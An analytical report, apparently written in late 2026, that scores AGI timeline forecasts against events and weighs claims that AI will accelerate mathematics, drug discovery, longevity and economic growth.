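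| Musk, September 2026 | Ahead of people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | Open | Mehta |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 | Open | Public remark |
| Altman, December 2026 | The singularity | "On the eve", no year | Too vague to score | Sanders |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Automated AI research (a goal) | March 2028 | Open | Redwood Research |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet met | Redwood Research |
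| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling holds | Open | Amodei |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | All human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 | Open | Public remark |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Open | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Open | Lifland and colleagues |
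| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if before 2100 | Open | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2047, if before 2100 | Open | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 | Open | AI Impacts |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026 | Todd |

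### The expert panel and the surveys

The LEAP panel is the best record of what people outside the companies expect, because it surveys the same people every month and checks their answers once the outcomes are known. It began in June 2025 with about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

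The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Under the panel's strict definition, an AGI must outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so their dates include the time it takes to convince people.

The median years, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the dates are later. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional forecast, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% somewhere around 2057. By the same arithmetic, they gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. These figures are rough because each combines medians taken across many people.

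The panel's nearer-term forecasts already look too late. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. By spring 2026, the best model had reached tasks of about three hours. Even if that length doubles only every seven months, the older, slower pace, it will pass eight hours in early 2027.

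But the panellists do revise their views. They rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

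Most specialists also expect AI to do good. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts predicted a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. But about two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

Surveys of AI researchers are larger but cruder. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. For a separate question, about when every occupation would become fully automatable, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. A machine that does every task better should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording,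 and quoting either date alone is misleading.

### Eighteen months of forecasts against events

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened since. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he sits on the LEAP panel and published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

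| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
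| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd forecast a higher FrontierMath score than most of the panel did, but his forecast was still far too low. He expected a time horizon of about six hours, which looked right in October. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

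The largest error was in research mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years early. The LEAP experts had given a 60% chance that AI would at least help substantially with a solution by 2040, and Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw rapid progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

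Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster pace didn't last. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so AI can quickly go from doing very badly on a test to doing well.

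Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a separate survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts were 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. They were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The respondents' FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's for 2026, so some of the underestimation Todd found may depend on who answered and when.

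Most of his errors and the panel's also follow from one mistake, doubting that the faster trend would continue, so ten missed forecasts are closer to one or two independent pieces of evidence. If the trend slows next year, the same people could look as if they expected progress too soon.

Todd's scoring also can't establish when AGI will arrive. FrontierMath problems have checkable answers, and no benchmark in his comparison covers deciding what to work on or getting better with practice. Time horizon comes closer, but Lifland and colleagues point out that nobody knows what horizon would mean AI could automate a programmer's work, or whether any finite horizon would. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so someone who badly underestimated AI at mathematics could still be right about the economy.

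His rule for company leaders doesn't narrow the date much. If six months can mean up to 18, Amodei's "year or two" could mean one to six years, which gives a range of 2027 to 2032. This assumes that errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast.

### How AI 2027 has held up

The most detailed forecast to test is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The authors have since stressed that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

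In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared 2025 with the scenario. They estimated a pace for each quantitative prediction, with 100% meaning on schedule and 50% meaning half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, so a change due in ten months would take about fifteen. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. That figure gave each category equal weight, while giving each prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July they raised their overall figure to about 75%.

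The individual results varied a good deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' central model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

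Most of the scenario's descriptions were also accurate. In it, AI agents for everyday errands struggle to find users in 2025 while coding agents begin to change programming, and both happened.

Revenue was later well above the scenario's figure, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then. The comparison for AI's contribution to research has changed even more. In February the authors thought it was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's figures are right, the scenario overestimated this acceleration in 2025 and underestimated it in late 2026.

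### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's date for powerful AI and tried to make the prediction precise enough to test. He defined powerful AI as systems that could do all or nearly all of three kinds of work: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as false. In late 2025 he gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

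He also estimated that, if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 and progress is smooth until then, AI should make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September, and should take over their work entirely by December. He himself expected them to be only about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026.

AI has advanced faster than Greenblatt forecast. He extrapolated an 80% time horizon of three hours for the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. He expected AI companies to be earning about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached that level by July 2026. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report may well be inflated, but it is less implausible given Greenblatt's rule of thumb that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by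 only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues infer the same 70% speedup for Anthropic from METR's assessment.

Yet Anthropic is also behind the schedule its prediction implies. In August 2026 its AI completed about a quarter of research and development work with only high-level supervision, so it has far to go to reach full automation by December. Greenblatt said he would raise his estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% if engineers were working three times as fast by June 2026. An estimate near 15% seems reasonable now. Anthropic's prediction will probably fail, but by much less than Greenblatt expected.

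Amodei has already missed a related forecast. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. At Anthropic itself, the share had passed 80% by May 2026. He was right about the direction but late by most of a year, roughly the error Todd found among company leaders.

### Why a short timeline does not identify an optimist

The AI Futures Project has published some of the earliest dates for AGI, and it wants AI companies to stop or slow down. The founders of Mechanize, who want to automate all work as soon as possible, thought in 2025 that AGI was decades away. Greenblatt, a safety researcher, argued for a later date than Anthropic did. He still thought that AI as capable as Anthropic described was more likely than not within ten years, and that society was "massively underpreparing" for it.

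Altman holds both optimistic and safety-focused views. In a podcast, he said humanity was on the eve of the singularity and called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist". But he also said there would have to be limits on how fast and how far AI improves itself, and he was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. He thought governments would need to cap how intelligent models become relative to humans, so that people can still understand them.

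On the LEAP panel, the public expects the slowest progress and is also the least hopeful about it. It puts the eight-hour milestone seven years later than the experts do, and is much less likely to think that AI will be good for the country. Expecting AGI soon makes both hopes and fears about it more urgent, but whether people are hopeful or fearful depends far more on whether they think anyone will be able to control it.

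### Motives

Company heads benefit from forecasting early dates for AGI because such forecasts help them raise money and hire people. Marcus accuses Musk of making projections that repeatedly miss in the direction that lifts his share price. Musk's dates have slipped, which is consistent with the accusation but also with sincere overconfidence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei acknowledged that AI companies praising the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists", and gave this as a reason for talking more about risks.

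Apart from Musk's, the leaders' dates mostly haven't been far too early, which suggests that sales talk isn't their main source. The leaders also know things that outsiders don't, because they see models months before release and direct the people trying to make the forecasts come true. That should help them more in forecasting the next product than in forecasting AGI.

Safety campaigners have a motive to predict early dates too, because a near date makes their warnings more urgent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei also complains that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and that they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. However, the AI Futures Project's record doesn't look like campaigning. At the start of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, didn't expect AI to automate programming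 until late 2029, which weakened the message of his own scenario. In April he moved the date to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project. He and Lifland published an assessment of their scenario, which found that it had predicted faster progress than occurred. The project's forecasters could still be sincerely biased, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose forecasting it as a career.

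Caution can bias a forecast too. Superforecasters earned their reputation on world politics, where it is often safe to bet that little will change, and that habit may be why they underestimated AI progress the most. Professional sceptics also have reputations to protect. Marcus says that AI has solved approximately none of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024, but he was wrong about Schmidt's forecast. He twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars that Musk's dates were wrong, and says he got no reply.

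## Faster science and longer lives

Optimists expect most of AGI's benefits to come through faster science, and their largest promises concern medicine. Amodei makes the fullest case for these in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes that "powerful AI" will arrive and asks what it could do in the five to ten years after that.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone on a task for weeks and do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory robots and human assistants. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

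To estimate what such a country would achieve, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help when something else is scarce? He lists five things that limit the return:

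- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that a far better computer can see only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow down even technologies that work.
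- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

He expects these limits to constrain research heavily at first and less over time, because only physical laws are absolute. A clever enough researcher can find ways around most of the other limits, for example by replacing a test on animals with one on cells.

Amodei thinks biology offers high returns to intelligence. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend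 on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once. He therefore guesses that powerful AI would make them at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

He says himself that the tenfold figure is a guess, and his reasons give more support for a speedup than for one of that size. Discoveries that someone could have made earlier are easy to name, but nobody has counted the ideas that looked just as promising and then failed in the laboratory. A country of geniuses would have many such failures too.

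Some critics think the returns are lower still. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who conjectures that intelligence has an upper bound, so improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. But Amodei's forecast would still hold if the bound were fairly low, since much of it depends on how many copies of the AI there are and how fast they run. Others find his forecast too tame, because he seems to assume that AI will stop improving soon after it passes the best humans. He replies in a footnote that AI probably will improve itself, but that the other limits will reduce the effect.

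### Ending disease

Amodei's list of what a compressed century might bring includes preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness, reducing cancer by 95% or more and extending the human lifespan to 150 years. He presents the list as a rough indication, and some of it goes beyond what his argument supports.

He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred. A 95% cut would take nearly 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of the existing trend to achieve that.

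Amodei's lifespan figure of 150 has a similar problem, because it assumes that life expectancy, which rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, will double again. Adding the same number of years again would give only 110. He acknowledges that most of the earlier gain came from saving children, and countries where few children now die can't repeat that. He was more guarded at Davos in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he argued that if doubling the lifespan would otherwise take a century, AI might do it in five to ten years.

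Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might cut drug design from years to months or even weeks, and that an end to all disease was within reach, perhaps within a decade or so. In January 2025 he hoped his own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, would have its first drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, but a year later he was aiming for the end of 2026.

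### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds more than a year, every year, to the remaining life expectancy of people at a given age. People would then gain more time each year than they use up. In 2024 he said that progress was adding about four months a year, and that people who look after their health would gain a full year every year by the early 2030s.

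Take a 70-year-old with 15 years left, and suppose for simplicity that each year lived uses up exactly one of them:

| Years from now | Progress adds 4 months a year | Progress adds 15 months a year | Progress adds 15 months a year for ten years, then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 years left | 15 years left | 15 years left |
| 10 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 20 | 7.5 |

Without any progress, this person would live to 85. Steady gains of four months a year would take them to about 92, and a decade above escape velocity followed by a halt would take them to about 97. So the ten-year burst adds only about five years more than slow progress that continues. To escape, people need progress in every later decade to match the first, including the decades when medicine has to deal with whatever kills people at 130.

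People who reached longevity escape velocity would still be mortal. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. If medicine kept a person's risk at that level permanently, they would have about a 50% chance of dying within 35 years.

The long-run rise in life expectancy is well below the threshold for escape velocity. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that women's life expectancy in the longest-lived country had risen by about three months a year since 1840, with no sign of speeding up. Amodei's tenfold acceleration would raise that to two and a half years a year, well above the threshold, for as long as it lasted. He says only that escape velocity might follow once people live to 150, and adds that it may not be biologically possible.

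### Mathematics, the easiest case

AI has already accelerated mathematics dramatically. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October the company released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen.

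On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture holds that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a brief time, so its focusing is much milder at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain computing problems are that hundreds of papers had relied on.

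Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof.

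Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Volunteers confirmed it in about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish:

1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted it long before, as part of Lean's standard library of mathematics.
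2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not some easier one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, agreed that it is.

Mathematicians can test a result more quickly and conclusively than scientists in any other field. Most of Amodei's five limits also don't apply to mathematics, since it needs no cells, patients or permits. A failed attempt uses only computing time, so OpenAI could fail on more than 3,600 problems while solving 372. A drug company that tested 4,000 compounds on people with the same success rate would ruin itself and probably harm many of its volunteers.

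Even here, people are now the slowest part of the process. Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in prose, and Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the proof works but don't explain it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, so the result is better evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt.

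Williams concedes that the ability behind these proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Biology is a good test of this because few of its answers can be checked without experiments.

### AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

New drugs go through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs in up to several hundred patients that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

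Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is the closest to approval. In a phase 2 trial, 259 patients took a placebo or one of four doses for twelve weeks. On each of the two highest doses, psoriasis became at least 75% less severe in about two-thirds of patients, compared with 6% on placebo. The drug's owner, Takeda, then reported success in two phase 3 trials. Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that in June 2026 the drug also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same enzyme, in a direct comparison. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in early 2027.

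People dispute how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Other companies had already chosen the same enzyme as a target, so the software helped find a better molecule, not a new way of treating psoriasis.

Rentosertib is a purer example, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. In a twelve-week phase 2 trial in China, 71 patients took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules. Those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more by the end, while those on placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally only get worse. But the two groups had just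 18 and 17 people, and their margins of error overlapped.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial. Two days earlier, *Nature Biotechnology* had published a further analysis of the phase 2 patients, using six "ageing clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from proteins. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*, reports that the drug may reverse predicted ageing, but nobody knows whether patients live longer when their predicted age falls. Amodei says the main thing longevity research lacks is probably a marker of ageing that stays reliable once people start designing drugs to improve it.

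Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) finds that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1 but might not keep that advantage in later phases.

The later phases matter more. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass phase 1, 23 pass phase 2 and 6 or 7 pass phase 3. If AI made every drug pass phase 1 and changed nothing else, about 9 would pass phase 3. Most drugs fail because they don't do enough for patients, and better chemistry can't fix that when researchers have misunderstood the disease.

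### What sets the pace

Rentosertib's history illustrates the main objection to Amodei's forecast. AI shortened the work that people do at computers, but the rest went at something like the normal speed. Insilico says it took about eighteen months to get from choosing the target to a molecule ready for the last tests before human trials. Those trials began in late 2021, and nearly five years later the drug had only just reached phase 3, which usually takes another one to four years.

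Bilodeau says drug development usually takes up to 15 years. If trials take seven of those, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the process only about twice as fast. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* describes the same problem in the research that comes before trials. To fit 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, researchers will have to run experiments on cells much faster and collect better data from them.

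Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics bear him out. For a standard trial comparing two groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

n ≈ 16/d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 people in each group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He also expects AI to build better animal and cell models, or even simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in people and developers need fewer rounds of trials.

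Safety testing is harder to speed up, even when a drug works well. A company must test about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Some outcomes also take a fixed time to appear. The COVID vaccine trials finished quickly because the pandemic was infecting volunteers who had received a placebo. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait for people to develop the disease, or else rely on an early marker of it, which they must first take the time to validate.

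The length of clinical trials matters more if each medical advance depends on earlier ones. If the discoveries of the next century are mostly independent, thousands of trials can run at once, and it hardly matters that each takes seven years. But if the century consists of ten generations of treatment, each building on results from the last, they would take 70 years with seven-year trials and ten years with one-year trials, which Amodei thinks are possible for drugs that work really well. His forecast therefore holds only if most treatments go as fast as the COVID vaccines did, or if most discoveries don't depend on trials of earlier ones. That seems plausible for infections and some cancers, but it is least plausible for ageing, where he promises the most.

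He has a better answer to people who expect society to ignore the results. Doctors and patients generally adopt medicines that work, even if AI spreads slowly through the wider economy, as new technology often does.

### Agreement about benefits, disagreement about order

Many safety-focused writers accept nearly all of this. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. It treats this as a reason to prepare for the dangers, because that decade would also bring a century's worth of new weapons and political upheavals. Campaigners who called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025 introduced their call by granting that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". Amodei reused his definition of powerful AI word for word when he wrote about its risks in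 2026.

The dispute is about whether alignment has to come before the cures. Amodei's forecast describes a world in which everything goes right. His five limits include human constraints, which he assumes an aligned AI would respect, and he leaves unaligned AI to the discussion of risks. Safety-focused critics reply that nobody yet knows how to make sure a country of geniuses is aligned, and that the cures have to wait until someone does. For Yudkowsky, the Riemann proof made the matter more urgent, and Williams quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium.

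People who want to halt work on the most general models can point out that AlphaFold and rentosertib came from specialised systems, which a halt could exempt. Amodei calls AlphaFold revolutionary, but he expects his tenfold acceleration to come from AI that does a biologist's whole job, including choosing the questions and running the experiments. A halt would delay that kind of AI. How many lives would be lost to the delay depends heavily on whether his tenfold guess is right.

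## Whether automated labour would make the economy grow explosively

Some optimists expect more abundance from automating ordinary work than from faster science, because an economy could manufacture its own workers if machines could do nearly every job. They think this could lead to explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years.

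### How machines that replace workers would change growth

An economy produces output with labour and capital, which means buildings and equipment, including computers and robots. A country can add capital each year by investing part of its output, but it can't add workers that way. A bakery that buys a second oven without hiring a second baker gains less from it than from the first. Extra capital adds less and less across a whole economy for the same reason, so in the long run growth in output per worker has to come from better technology.

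Machines that could do everything workers do would remove this limit, because the bakery could buy a baker along with the oven. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat this as a case in which output is proportional to capital alone. With a fixed level of technology, the growth rate is then

growth = s(Y/K) − d

Here Y is a year's output, K is the stock of capital, s is the share of output that people invest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose s is 25% and d is 5%:

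- If a dollar of capital produces $0.30 a year, growth is 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5%.
- If a dollar of capital produces $1.50 a year, growth is 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.05 = 0.325, or 32.5%.

So full automation isn't enough for explosive growth. The 2.5% economy has no human workers and still grows at a familiar rate. To grow at 32.5%, it needs capital that produces output worth its own cost in eight months. An automated worker that produces $60,000 a year could cost at most $40,000, including its tools, its workspace and its share of the power station. The model of the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts with capital worth two and a half years of output, so each dollar of capital produces $0.40 a year. Machines would have to produce nearly four times as much per dollar as today's capital does, without the people who now operate it.

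Explosive growth would also require the machines to last. Buildings stand for decades, but AI chips become obsolete within a few years. If the average piece of capital lost 30% of its value each year, growth in the example would fall from 32.5% to 7.5%, and people would have to invest 40% of output to raise it to 30%.

Better ideas can raise output per dollar of capital over time. If technology improves by 2% a year, the slow economy in the example needs about 75 years to reach 30% growth, compared with about 13 years if technology improves by 10% a year. When machines also do the research, more capital means more researchers, so ideas arrive faster as the economy grows. The loop in which AI improves AI software is a special case. Aghion and colleagues show that output in such a model can become infinite at a definite date if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. As with the software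 loop, some limit must slow growth before that date, and we can't tell from the model how high growth would get first.

### A loop that has run before

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argues that economic growth has accelerated before. For most of the past 10,000 years, better ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. The world economy's growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%.

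Around 1880 the loop between wealth and population growth broke because people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year ever since. AI workers could restore the loop, since a richer economy could always build more of them.

Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, asked whether economics ruled out her forecast of transformative AI this century. He concluded that economics did not rule it out, and that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". He thought stagnation was plausible too, because the number of human researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows.

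This is better evidence than Kurzweil's chart of milestones, because Davidson can explain both why growth accelerated and why the acceleration stopped. But the early output figures, such as those for 10,000 BCE, are reconstructions rather than measurements. A simple curve fitted to them shouldn't be extrapolated, because it reaches infinite output in 2047, which is impossible.

Economists who answered an earlier survey on growth to 2100 were far more conservative. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year. Davidson points out that the survey reminded them of twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention advanced AI.

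### What the models assume about AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who both later helped found Mechanize, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. One of their arguments starts from an estimate, based on American data, that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling the machines, including the AI workers, also doubles production, then doubling both machines and research effort gives about 2.5 times the output. Each round of investment can therefore pay for a larger one, and growth accelerates. It would still accelerate if doubling the machines raised production by only a little over 60%.

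Another of their arguments needs no new ideas at all. In a simple model of the American economy, growth passes 30% if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output invested. At 25%, the limit is about $21,000. From the price of AI chips in 2023, and an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second, they put the computing for one AI worker at about $15,000. If the brain performs 10¹⁶, the cost is $150,000 and the argument fails at those prices. They expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would bring the higher figure below $10,000 within a decade.

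Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 figure leaves out the cost of robots. An industrial robot for spot welding cost about $100,000, so an AI worker that needed one would cost more than five times the limit. Office work doesn't require a robot body, but building houses and power stations does, and the economy would need many more of both. They acknowledge the omission and expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them.

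In *GATE*, the economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, investment buys compute, more compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and the extra output funds more investment. The people who worked on the model were surprised by how little automation it needed to produce very fast growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year once AI can do between 50% and 70%.

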